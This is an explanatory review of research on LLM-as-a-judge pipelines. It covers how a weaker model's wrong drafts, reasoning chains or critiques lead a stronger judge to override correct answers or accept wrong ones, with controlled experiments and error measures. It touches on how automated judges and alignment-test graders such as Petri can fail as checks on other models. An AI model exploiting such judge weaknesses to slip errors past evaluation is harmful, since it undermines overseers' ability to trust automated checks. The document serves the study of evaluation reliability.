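# How a Weaker Model's Flawed Reasoning Degrades a Stronger Judge

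## Judges, upstream analysis and how harm is measured

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. It might decide whether an answer is correct, which of two summaries is better, or whether a transcript shows a model lying to its user. Some judges receive only the output they have to assess. Others come at the end of a pipeline, a series of model calls in which each call's output feeds the next, and also receive another model's reasoning, preferred answer or criticisms. When that other model is weaker than the judge and its work contains a mistake, the judge can do worse than it would have done without help.

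The arrangement is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, which *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines as using a powerful model and a set of judging instructions to evaluate other models' outputs. Much of its appeal is price. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes model judges as a low-cost substitute for human graders that scales to large test sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes two common forms. In one, the judge compares several outputs and picks the best. In the other, it grades each output separately against a rubric or an answer key, which makes errors easier to count because each verdict is either right or wrong.

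These verdicts can affect assessments of a model's alignment. In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a set of alignment tests called Petri. An "auditor" model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In research on flawed help, "judge" needs a slightly wider meaning than usual: any model or person that gives the final verdict or answer. For example, a model that reads another model's draft and then writes the final database query is a judge. The upstream model is the system whose work the judge reads. Raw output is the bare answer, code or text being assessed, and upstream analysis is anything else the upstream model passes on.

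A "stronger" judge is more accurate on the task when working alone, whether or not it is bigger or newer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge was the same model that wrote the drafts. That model, gpt-4o-mini, drafted answers to 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and got half of them right. Given the relevant paragraphs and no drafts, it answered 159 correctly.

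### Why pipelines pass work along, and what they pass

Designers give a judge a weaker model's analysis partly to save money, because a cheap model can do the long reading and drafting and an expensive one can check the result without starting over. The analysis may also supply information the judge lacks. A judge that sees only the answer "1958" and does not know the date has little to go on, and *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) began from the idea that the steps behind an answer might help. Designers also hope for a cross-check. Gong and colleagues describe the common assumption that the judge benefits if the upstream model is right and relies on its own evidence if that model is wrong.

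Automated search also produces this structure. Gong and colleagues ran AFlow, a program that searches for good multi-model workflows, on two question-answering benchmarks, and both times it selected a workflow in which one model drafts and another finalizes. On HotpotQA, that workflow scored 0.768 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.201 for a single model. These scores compare whole workflows, so they do not isolate what the second model gained from reading the draft.

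Upstream analysis comes in four main kinds. One is the *reasoning chain*, the series of steps a model writes before its answer. In an example from Tu and colleagues, a model is asked when Toyota first came to the United States. It recalls that the first car was sold in 1958, notes that some sources might give 1957, and settles on 1958. The answer key gives 1957. A judge that reads the chain sees both the model's doubt and its confident conclusion.

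A *reference answer* is the standard the judge grades against. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a paper on a Polish legal qualifying exam, describes the simplest version, in which the judge receives the generated text and the reference and assesses how far the text reflects the reference's features. If a weaker model wrote the reference, its mistakes become part of the standard.

A *critique or verdict* is an opinion on the raw output. For example, an upstream reviewer of a code patch might write that the loop skips the last element and that the patch should fail.

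A *draft conclusion* is a proposed final answer that the judge may keep or change. In one task used by Gong and colleagues, the judge receives a database's structure, a question and another model's draft query, and is told that the draft may be wrong and to correct it if needed. Messages often combine a draft conclusion with other kinds of analysis. Most drafts in that study came with the reasoning that led to them, and it takes extra experiments to tell whether the draft or the reasoning influenced the judge.

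### The measures

*Message value* is the judge's accuracy with the upstream analysis minus its accuracy without it. Gong and colleagues write it as τ = Acc(shown) − Acc(hidden), in percentage points. A positive value means the analysis helped on average.

An *override* is a case that the judge gets right alone but wrong when given the upstream model's analysis. If the judge adopts the upstream model's wrong answer, the override is a *substitution*.

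For judges that grade answers as right or wrong, there are two ways to fail. *False acceptance* is judging a wrong answer to be right, and *false rejection* is judging a right answer to be wrong. Lee and colleagues define both rates conditionally. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge accepts an answer that is right (its sensitivity) and q₀ the probability that it rejects one that is wrong (its specificity). The false rejection rate is then 1 − q₁, a share of right answers only, and the false acceptance rate is 1 − q₀, a share of wrong answers only. If a fraction θ of the answers is truly right, the judge will accept a fraction

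p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

False acceptances raise p and false rejections lower it, so the two errors can cancel. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent. It accepts 60 percent of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and 84 percent of those from a model that is right 90 percent of the time. If the model's true accuracy is 75 percent, the judge accepts exactly 75 percent of its answers, even though the judge's error rates are unchanged.

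Some studies don't use these denominators and instead report false acceptances as a share of all items, which can give a much smaller figure. Tu and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B judge its own answers to 500 grade-school mathematics problems, of which 94 percent were right. Seeing the reasoning chains raised the judge's accuracy from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, while the paper's figure for "overconfidence" rose from 2.4 to 5.2 percent. Those percentages are shares of all 500 answers, but only 30 answers were wrong. The judge went from accepting 12 of those 30 to accepting 26. It had become more lenient with right and wrong answers alike, which raises accuracy on a test where nearly every answer is right.

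The paper's text defines overconfidence as a share of wrong answers, but the reported figures are shares of all answers. In nearly every row, the judge's accuracy, false acceptances and false rejections add up to 100 percent, which is possible only if all three are shares of the same total. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, the same judge's overconfidence of 65.8 percent with reasoning chains corresponds to about 86 percent of the wrong answers.

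Many papers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses both kappa and plain accuracy to measure a judge's validity. Interpreting kappa requires some caution when nearly all cases fall in one category. Two annotators working for Gong and colleagues agreed on 59 of 60 model transcripts, yet kappa was only 0.66, because chance alone would have produced about 95 percent agreement.

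### Why extra information should not hurt

Gong and colleagues take their baseline from decision theory. Work on the value of information by David Blackwell (1953) and Ronald Howard (1966) implies that an additional signal cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. If x is what the judge sees anyway and m is the upstream analysis, any rule f(x) that the judge could follow without m is still available with it, because the judge can ignore m. The best rule of the form g(x, m) is therefore at least as accurate as the best rule of the form f(x).

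If message value is still negative, the judge is failing to ignore an analysis it would have done better to ignore. This isn't very surprising for a language model, because the analysis enters the same context as everything else, and an instruction to disregard it only adds more text to that context.

The theorem is about averages, however, so a judge is malfunctioning if the message value is negative over a representative set of cases. An override is not a malfunction in itself. Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure of its own answer and knows that the upstream model is right 95 percent of the time on such cases. The judge should follow the upstream model, even though it will sometimes lose a case that it had right. A loss on the cases where the upstream model was wrong is not a malfunction either, since the judge cannot know in advance which cases those are. A message value of zero meets the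 theorem's minimum, but the judge may still be much less accurate than it could be.

### An invented example

In an example with 100 cases, the judge alone gets 80 right and the upstream model gets 60 right. The judge then sees the upstream analysis on every case.

| | Cases | Judge alone | Judge with analysis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream right | 60 | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Upstream wrong | 40 | 30 | 22 | −8 |
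| All | 100 | 80 | 79 | −1 |

Message value is about +12 points where the upstream model is right and −20 points where it is wrong. These effects nearly cancel in the bottom row, where the total changes by only one case out of 100, a difference indistinguishable from noise. A judge that could tell when the upstream model was right would have kept the 57 correct answers it gave with the analysis in those cases and the 30 it gave without the analysis in the others, for a total of 87.

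The choice of denominator matters here too, because a paper could report the same loss of 8 as any of three percentages. It is 8 percent of all cases, 20 percent of the cases where the upstream model was wrong, and about 27 percent of the 30 such cases that the judge got right on its own. The true override rate could be higher than 27 percent, because 8 is a net figure and some gains may have offset further losses.

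The bottom row also depends on how often the upstream model is right. If it were right on 80 cases and the rates of gain and loss stayed the same, the judge's total would rise by about 5 instead of falling by 1. Gains and losses also nearly cancelled in the controlled hand-off experiments of Gong and colleagues. When the judge had its own evidence, the average message value was −0.6 points, although the messages led the judges to get about one in nine of the cases wrong that they had right alone.

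### What a fair test needs

The basic comparison tests the same judge on the same raw outputs, with and without the upstream analysis. For the condition without it, Gong and colleagues replace the upstream reasoning and answer with "N/A" and keep the rest of the prompt identical. Holding the outputs fixed is important because a judge's error rates vary with which model's answers it is grading. Fiedler measured this with Youden's J, which is q₁ + q₀ − 1, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Testing the judge with the analysis on one model's answers and without it on another's could produce a gap of that size even if the analysis had no effect.

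The results then need to be split by whether the upstream model was right, as in the table. Depending on the kind of analysis, "right" refers to the reference answer, the critique's verdict or the draft. When the analysis is the reasoning behind the answer being judged, the upstream model is wrong exactly when that answer is wrong, so a rise in the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) measures the harm without a split.

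Splitting cases by whether the judge was right alone is also useful, but the split fixes the sign of any effect. Message value can only be zero or negative on cases the judge solved alone, and zero or positive on cases it failed. Some of the apparent losses will come from lucky guesses that the judge would not have repeated. Gong and colleagues reduce this problem by running the judge alone three times and counting a case as solvable only if it succeeds at least twice.

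The remaining possibility is that the review step itself causes the harm, since a judge asked to review an answer may change it whatever the upstream message contains. Jie Huang and colleagues found earlier that models asked to correct themselves without outside feedback get worse. To control for this, Gong and colleagues gave three judges the same review step on HotpotQA, with either the upstream message or a neutral placeholder. Where the upstream answer was wrong, 47 answers were right with the placeholder and wrong with the message, and 5 showed the reverse. If the review step alone caused the harm, the two counts should have been about equal.

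## When an upstream answer replaces the judge's own

Gong and colleagues found a near-zero average message value because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In their experiments, an upstream model drafts an answer, and a judge with its own evidence gives the final one. The drafts often helped when the judge would have failed alone. But when a draft was wrong, judges sometimes replaced an answer that their own evidence supported with the draft's answer.

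This substitution differs from ordinary confusion. If the judge were merely distracted by a longer prompt, it would make many kinds of mistakes, and only some would happen to match the draft.

### The hand-off experiment

The study used 750 questions from five benchmarks. BIRD (150 questions) tests writing database queries in SQL. HotpotQA (200), LBMusique (160) and 2WikiMultihopQA (120) contain questions that require several facts, and DROP (120) tests reading comprehension. In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the drafts. Five models served as judge: gpt-4o-mini itself, deepseek-v3.2, Moonshot's kimi-k2.6, Zhipu's glm-5 and Alibaba's qwen3.6-plus. This gave 25 combinations of judge and benchmark.

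Each judge answered every question under four conditions, with or without its own evidence and with or without the draft. For HotpotQA, the evidence was the exact paragraphs that contain the answer, and for BIRD, it was a full description of the database. In further runs, the judge saw a rewritten message that argued for the opposite conclusion.

On HotpotQA, the draft raised gpt-4o-mini's accuracy from 33.1 to 67.4 percent without the paragraphs but lowered it from 72.9 to 67.2 percent with them. In all 25 combinations, the draft was less useful to a judge that had evidence. This is unsurprising, since a judge that knows almost nothing has the most to gain from any message.

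The paragraphs raised gpt-4o-mini's accuracy by about 40 points when it worked alone, but made almost no difference once it had the draft, when the two accuracies were 67.4 and 67.2 percent. On LBMusique, 2WikiMultihopQA and DROP, evidence added 27 to 49 points without the draft and less than 2 points with it. BIRD was a partial exception, since evidence added 34 points without the draft and still added about 9 with it.

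### How often judges lost a right answer

Across all 25 combinations, the judges could solve 2,667 items on their own, and they got 297 of these wrong after seeing the draft, an override rate of 11.1 percent. The rate ranged from 1.5 percent for gpt-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32 percent for kimi-k2.6 on BIRD (24 of 75 items).

These rates understate the risk from a wrong draft, because the denominator includes items where the draft was right. The paper's abstract presents the 32 percent as the effect of incorrect messages, but it is a share of all 75 BIRD items that kimi-k2.6 solved alone. Most of the damage did come from wrong drafts. The upstream answer was wrong in 250 of the 279 overrides where it could be checked.

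One later control experiment measured the effect more cleanly by using only HotpotQA questions that the judge could answer alone and the upstream model had got wrong. When shown the upstream model's draft, gpt-4o-mini missed 17 of 64 questions (27 percent), deepseek-v3.2 missed 10 of 64 (16 percent) and kimi-k2.6 missed 3 of 70 (4 percent).

In 77 of 82 audited overrides (94 percent), the judge's final answer matched the upstream model's specific wrong answer. The audit covered gpt-4o-mini on LBMusique and four judges on HotpotQA, including gpt-5.4, which was not one of the main five. It did not cover BIRD, where overrides were most common. In the control experiment on source labels, the answers matched in 49 of 51 cases.

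Other set-ups produce less substitution. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence along with a wrong earlier answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly when it was not shown the wrong answer. When a message insisted on the wrong answer, the model no longer answered 67 of them correctly. It adopted the suggested answer in only 19 of those cases and declined to answer in 34, and most of the rest were other mistakes. A judge that can abstain may also fail by declining to answer, so an override rate alone does not measure how often the judge copied.

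Copying is also much more common than overriding. On the 92 BIRD items with a wrong draft, gpt-4o-mini's final query followed the upstream error 93 percent of the time. The model would have failed most of those items without the draft, so those failures do not count as overrides or lower message value. They still matter to anyone who added the judge as a check, because it caught almost none of the upstream errors.

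### When the judge really is the stronger one

The judge isn't always stronger than the small model that writes the drafts. In ten of the 25 combinations, the judge was no more accurate than the upstream model when it worked from its evidence alone. The table gives message value with evidence, in percentage points, and marks those ten with an asterisk.

| Benchmark | Upstream accuracy (%) | gpt-4o-mini | deepseek-v3.2 | kimi-k2.6 | glm-5 | qwen3.6-plus |
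|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 38.7 | +1.3* | −4.0 | −12.0 | −12.7 | −4.7 |
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | −5.7 | −5.2 | −5.8 | −3.4 | −6.3 |
| LBMusique | 56.2 | +7.7* | +10.5* | −10.2 | −5.9 | −5.4 |
| DROP | 81.7 | +23.2* | +20.0* | +7.5 | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 86.7 | +21.8* | +16.8* | −7.1* | −7.8* | −6.1* |

The average over the whole table is −0.6 points (95 percent interval −4.1 to +3.3). It is about −5 points for the 15 combinations with a stronger judge, 13 of which are negative, and about +8 for the other ten. The overall average is close to zero largely because judges that could benefit from the upstream model offset these losses. Some individual values could be chance, including the losses of deepseek-v3.2 and qwen3.6-plus on BIRD. The three negative values on 2WikiMultihopQA are odd, since the upstream model was slightly more accurate there than the judges it harmed.

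"Stronger" in this table can also mean better informed. When gpt-4o-mini judges its own drafts on HotpotQA, its advantage comes from having the paragraphs, not from greater ability. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) removed that difference by giving both models the same question and no extra evidence. They tested 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics, knowledge, code and reasoning. The judge read the other model's full solution, with a warning that it might be wrong, and returned a final solution.

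When the stronger model judged the weaker model's solution, its final answers were on average 7.6 points more accurate than the weaker model's but 3.1 points less accurate than those it gave alone. Only one of the 48 stronger judges did significantly better with the weaker model's solution than without it. Of all questions, the judges gained 8.7 percent that they would have missed alone and lost 11.7 percent that they would have got right. They therefore lost about 19 percent of the questions they could solve alone, compared with 11.1 percent for the judges tested by Gong and colleagues, where the judges also had evidence to rely on.

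The losses were heaviest on questions that only the stronger model could solve. After reading the weaker model's solution, the stronger model got only 40 percent of them right, and 53 percent of its wrong answers matched the weaker model's. One question asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B had answered 11 on its own, but as the judge it stated the correct bound of 31, copied the list that stopped at 29, and answered 10.

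A wide gap in ability helped the stronger model keep a larger share of its correct answers but did not reduce the total loss. When the two models were at least 14 points apart, the stronger one kept 60 percent of the answers that only it had right, compared with 33 percent for closer pairs. But questions that only the stronger model had right made up 30 percent of the test for the distant pairs and 14 percent for the closer ones. The stronger model therefore lost correct answers on roughly 12 percent of all questions in the distant pairs and about 9 percent in the closer ones.

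The size of the harm also depends on the task. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) had GPT-5-mini review drafts from Gemini Flash Lite, and Gemini Flash review drafts from GPT-4o-mini. They compared each real draft with an empty one in the same format. The weak drafts made no significant difference on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, but on programming problems they lowered scores by 3.1 points for the first pair and 7.9 for the second. For the first pair, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning, Li and Yu suggest that a strong model can discard a poor argument for a multiple-choice answer and solve the question from scratch, but that with code it tends to edit the draft and keep its structure.

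In their programming results, the measured effect of a weak draft also depends on the baseline. Gemini Flash solved 43.1 percent of the problems when asked directly, 78.1 percent when given a weak draft to review, and 86.0 percent when given an empty function to review. Asking the model to repair a program instead of writing one therefore added about 43 points, and the content of the draft took away about 8. Comparing the draft only with the direct prompt would show a 35-point gain and miss that loss.

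There is less evidence on newer models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running GPT-5.5, review each other's code. Reviews by Claude, the stronger model, raised Codex's pass rate from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. Zhang and Shrestha point out that Claude alone scored 91.4 percent. The 1.7-point difference is small and comes from a single pair, but it is in the same direction as the earlier results.

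### Testing other explanations

Reading a draft could make a judge miss questions it would otherwise get right, for reasons unrelated to the draft's conclusion. Gong and colleagues ran separate controls for several of these reasons.

In the first control, another model, qwen3.7-max, rewrote each message to argue for a different answer in the same step-by-step format. On the HotpotQA questions that the upstream model had answered correctly, gpt-4o-mini was right 90.8 percent of the time with no message, 96.0 percent with the original and 57.0 percent with the corrupted version. In all 11 combinations of judge and benchmark tested, corrupting right conclusions lowered accuracy and correcting wrong ones raised it. If the messages had only distracted the judge or repeated what it already knew, the direction of the conclusion should not have mattered. The corrected messages are weaker evidence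 than the corrupted ones because a more capable model had added new and better information to them.

Rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so a second control changed as little as possible. The editing model replaced the final answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. It left the original, sound reasoning in place, so the message argued for one answer but gave another in its last line. On LBMusique, gpt-4o-mini then answered 12 of the 48 questions it could solve alone incorrectly, and deepseek-v3.2 missed 13 of 51. On HotpotQA, they missed 9 of 81 and 10 of 80. The edit had little effect on kimi-k2.6 and almost none on any judge's database queries.

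A wrong final line alone can therefore change the answer, at least for some judges on short factual questions. Reasoning that supports the wrong answer makes the effect larger. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models adopted a wrong answer 22.6 points more often when it came with reasoning specific to the question than when it came alone. The experiment used questions selected because GPT-4o had seemed easy to sway on them, so the size of the difference may not hold elsewhere.

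The usual prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, so changing that label tested whether the judges were deferring to a colleague. On the 64 HotpotQA questions described above, gpt-4o-mini lost 17 with the teammate label, 16 when the prompt called the draft the output of an unverified tool, and 18 when the draft had no label. It still lost 16 when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft, but only 1 when the draft was hidden. The word "teammate" was evidently not the cause of the losses, though this finding doesn't extend to labels that claim authority. The same test on LBMusique had too few questions to be conclusive.

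The draft seems to cause more lost answers than a second look at the question does by itself. On BIRD, the judge had the same number of attempts with and without the draft. Gpt-4o-mini lost 17 right answers with it and 2 without it, and deepseek-v3.2 lost 9 and 0. The placeholder test on HotpotQA also suggested that the message caused the overrides, but two of the judges made fewer overrides than in the main experiment on the same benchmark: 9 instead of 18 for deepseek-v3.2, and 4 instead of 19 for kimi-k2.6. A judge's override rate seems to depend a good deal on how the prompt presents the task.

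Zhang and Shrestha tested the same explanation by showing judges their own earlier solutions instead of the other model's. Where only the judge had been right, judges shown their own solutions kept 467 of 468 right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions, compared with 306 and 218 when they saw the other model's solution. These totals include some pairs in which the judge was the weaker model. A preference for their own writing may have helped the judges keep their answers, but the review step clearly didn't make them drop right answers at random.

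Gong and colleagues tested whether a draft sways the judge only because the judge reads it before forming a view. They had the judge answer from the evidence first, recorded that answer, and then showed the judge the draft. Correct drafts still helped, but wrong ones still led the judge to abandon answers it had just given.

Zhang and Shrestha tried a single-prompt version on four pairs. The prompt contained the draft but told the judge to write down its own answer before using it. The judges kept 55 percent of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61 percent under the ordinary prompt. When the judge wrote down a right answer and the draft was wrong, the final answer stayed right in 143 of 144 cases. The judges lost right answers earlier, because with the draft already in the prompt, the answer they wrote down often differed from the one they gave alone. Of 479 written answers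 that differed, 270 matched the draft's.

The last control checked for scoring errors, since a message could change the format of the judge's answer and cause an automatic grader to mark a right answer wrong. Gong and colleagues rescored the answers by extracting a plain yes or no where the question called for one. This lowered the override rate on some benchmarks but did not remove the effect.

### Right evidence, wrong answer

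The reasoning that the judges wrote out suggests that at least two of them still read their evidence once they have a draft. Among 112 overrides on HotpotQA and LBMusique in which the prompt had asked the judge to think step by step, deepseek-v3.2 cited relevant evidence in 97 percent of its overrides and kimi-k2.6 in all of its overrides. Both then gave the upstream model's wrong answer.

One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. The evidence listed Wang's birthplace as Hong Kong and Richter's as Connecticut. Working alone, deepseek-v3.2 answered correctly, but the draft's answer was Wang. When deepseek-v3.2 saw the draft, it quoted both birthplaces, remarked that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency".

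In other cases the judge adjusted its reading to fit the draft. Asked without a draft when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, deepseek-v3.2 found wins in 2005 and 2010 and gave the later one. When it saw a draft that said 2005, it quoted only the passage about the 2005 win. Asked without a draft for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone with the Wind*, it correctly named Vivien Leigh's husband, Laurence Olivier. When it saw a draft that said Rhett Butler, it decided that the question was about the character's marriage.

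These traces show that the judge was using the relevant evidence, but not why it adopted the draft's answer. The annotators could not consistently separate cases in which the judge noticed a conflict from cases in which it explained the conflict away. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. The pattern does not hold for every judge, either. Despite the instruction to reason, gpt-4o-mini wrote no real reasoning in 76 percent of its overrides, and gpt-5.4 wrote none in 87 percent.

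Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably lower the override rate. The paper's main text and appendix differ on the HotpotQA results. The main text reports modest reductions for two of four models and increases for the other two, while the appendix reports almost no change for three and a rise from 15 to 32 percent for gpt-5.4. On LBMusique, the method cut kimi-k2.6's override rate from 91 to 45 percent, but only 11 questions could be compared.

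The same instruction worked much better against errors the researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut deepseek-v3.2's override rate from 45 to 9 percent and kimi-k2.6's from 15 to 1 percent. The upstream model's natural errors were evidently harder to resist, so a defence that passes a test with planted errors may still fail in use.

Models that reason at length by default may do better than models instructed to think. Zhang and Shrestha tested Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems with its built-in thinking mode on. When it reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93 percent of the correct answers that it had reached alone and Llama had not, up from 77 percent. It lost 18 and replaced only 3 of those with Llama's answer. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it lost 21 of 64 such answers and replaced 14 of those with the stronger model's answer. It resisted the weaker model and deferred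 to the stronger one, as a sensible judge would. In both cases its accuracy as a reviewer was still about 3 points below its accuracy alone, though some of that may be chance, because its answers can vary between runs with thinking on. The result covers one small model on one kind of problem. If it held more widely, substitution by weaker upstream models would be less of a concern with current reasoning models than the main experiments suggest.

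### Better upstream models and useful wrong drafts

A better upstream model reduces the number of overrides without necessarily changing how the judge responds to a wrong draft. For overrides caused by wrong drafts, the expected number is

N × P(draft wrong) × P(judge right alone | draft wrong) × P(judge switches | draft wrong, judge right alone),

where N is the number of questions. The HotpotQA figures for gpt-4o-mini give 200 × 0.50 × 0.64 × 0.27, or about 17. As an upstream model, gpt-5.4 was wrong on only 15.5 percent of the same questions. If the last two factors stayed the same, the number would fall to about 5. An upgrade acts mainly on the first of the three probabilities. It may lower the second, because the errors that remain are probably on harder questions, and it could raise the third if a better model's mistakes are more plausible.

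Gong and colleagues tried this with gpt-5.4, kimi-k2.6 and qwen-plus as upstream models. On HotpotQA, message value with evidence rose from −5.7 points to between +1.0 and +4.4. Overrides fell as the upstream model improved but did not disappear.

A less accurate upstream model does not always harm the judge. On LBMusique, the judge alone answered about 48 percent of the questions correctly. Drafts from qwen-plus were right only 37.5 percent of the time but raised the judge's accuracy by 16.1 points. Drafts from kimi-k2.6 were right 45.6 percent of the time and raised it by 20.4 points. Even on the 87 questions that kimi-k2.6 answered incorrectly, its drafts helped the judge by an average of 10.5 points.

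The paper explains this by splitting the 87 questions according to whether the judge could answer them alone. The wrong messages lowered its score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions it could answer and raised it by 19.1 points on the 69 it could not. Such a split fixes the direction of each effect in advance, so the loss on the 18 proves little by itself. The content of the messages is better evidence. The wrong messages helped on 22 questions, and in 86 percent of those the right answer appeared in kimi-k2.6's reasoning. The model had looked up the right facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, and the judge could use the facts.

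*Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports other messages of this kind. Five copies of a model each proposed an answer, and another copy combined them. The researchers measured each message's contribution by removing it and running the final step again. In one engineering problem, all five proposals were wrong, but one that answered 1.73 mm contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm. The final model was right in 13 of 40 runs with that message and in none of 20 without it. Removing a different wrong message from the same set produced 19 right answers in 20 runs.

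Useful wrong messages were uncommon, and the researchers had to search for them. They picked 73 candidates written by Google's Gemma model, and 34 of these helped again in fresh runs. The result depended heavily on one of the five benchmarks, and the evidence for gpt-oss was weaker, but the result fits the kimi-k2.6 case. A draft that ends in the wrong answer can help a judge that would otherwise fail, though it is a risk for one that would otherwise succeed.

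### Poorer evidence, longer answers and grading

The judges in Gong and colleagues' study had nearly perfect evidence, but real pipelines often retrieve incomplete or irrelevant documents. Poorer evidence would probably make judges follow wrong drafts more readily. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how well models resisted wrong answers from other models on three tests. Resistance was 74.9 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 41.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, and 17.8 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a model cannot work out.

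Receptivity, the readiness to accept a right answer from others, rose from 59.6 to 94.3 percent over the same three tests. With worse evidence, the judge would also have fewer right answers of its own to give up. It should therefore switch more often, but overall accuracy could rise or fall, depending mostly on how often the upstream model is right.

In every task in that study, the judge produces its own short answer or database query, which a program can check. A grading judge has to accept or reject someone else's answer. The effect could plausibly carry over to grading, because a grader that works out the solution before comparing it with the output could adopt a wrong draft in the same way. But the 94 percent figure has no useful counterpart in grading. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that drops the correct one must give the other, so every override caused by a wrong upstream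 verdict would count as a substitution. Studies of grading have to measure the harm through false acceptances and false rejections instead.

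## Showing the judge the reasoning behind an answer

A judge can grade an answer alone or with the reasoning chain that led to it. The chain might expose a mistake that isn't visible in the answer alone, or it might make a wrong answer look well founded. Tu and colleagues compared the two conditions using answers and chains from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Up to ten judges marked each answer with and without its chain. The test used 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics.

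The judges had no reference answer. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and the paper counts every "uncertain" as a rejection.

### Two opposite failures

The table gives results for Natural Questions with answers from Qwen3-8B, of which 23.2 percent were right. It restates the paper's error figures as shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is the score the judge would get if half the answers were right and its error rates stayed the same. Each cell shows the percentage without the chain, then with it.

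| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 67 → 55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.0 → 41.4 | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 | 68 → 60 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4 → 52.8 | 19 → 57 | 25 → 15 | 78 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 73 → 76 |
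| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 81 → 74 |

All seven weaker judges (three Qwen3, two Llama and two GLM-4 models) did worse with the reasoning chain because they accepted more wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, 34 percent of all answers were wrong ones that it rejected at first and accepted after reading the chain. One question was who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns", and the correct answer is Lisa Stelly. The chain first placed the song on the wrong album. It then included a guess that the girl might be a fan, gave the name Amanda Kessel, and a few sentences later presented that guess as a fact.

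Two of the three stronger judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude, became much stricter when shown the chain, accepting far fewer wrong answers but also rejecting more right ones. Claude rejected 11 of the 116 right answers without the chain and 51 with it. Its agreement with the truth still rose by 8.2 points because 77 percent of the answers were wrong, which favors a stricter judge. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the same error rates would have lowered its agreement from 81 to 74 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only one of the ten judges to improve on this even-mix measure, called balanced accuracy.

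Claude did not improve with the other Qwen3 generators. Its agreement stayed at 77.2 percent for answers from Qwen3-14B and fell from 73.0 to 70.4 percent for those from Qwen3-32B. In both runs, Claude rejected well over half of the right answers even without the chain. The paper does not explain why Claude's starting point was so different.

The harm to weaker judges also varied. The paper includes a second run on Natural Questions, in which the generator had to answer and then label its answer as certain or uncertain. The chain barely changed Qwen3-8B's agreement as a judge in that run (63.4 percent without it and 63.3 percent with it) and improved Qwen3-32B's. The questions seem to have been easier, and the chains may have expressed more uncertainty, which would have warned the judge. The 25-point fall in the main experiment is therefore not typical of weak judges.

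In that second run, Qwen3-8B judged its answer in the same reply that produced it. Its agreement was 63.2 percent, almost the same as when a fresh copy of the model read the chain and judged the answer.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

False rejection was worst on HotpotQA, where 133 of Qwen3-8B's 500 answers were right. Claude rejected 30 of these without seeing the reasoning chain and 109 after seeing it, and its agreement with the truth fell from 84.6 to 78.4 percent. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with the truth 73.4 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1's false rejections rose from 50 to 91 and GPT-4o's from 28 to 50. Claude's agreement on HotpotQA also fell by 4.2 and 1.4 points when it saw chains from the two larger Qwen3 models.

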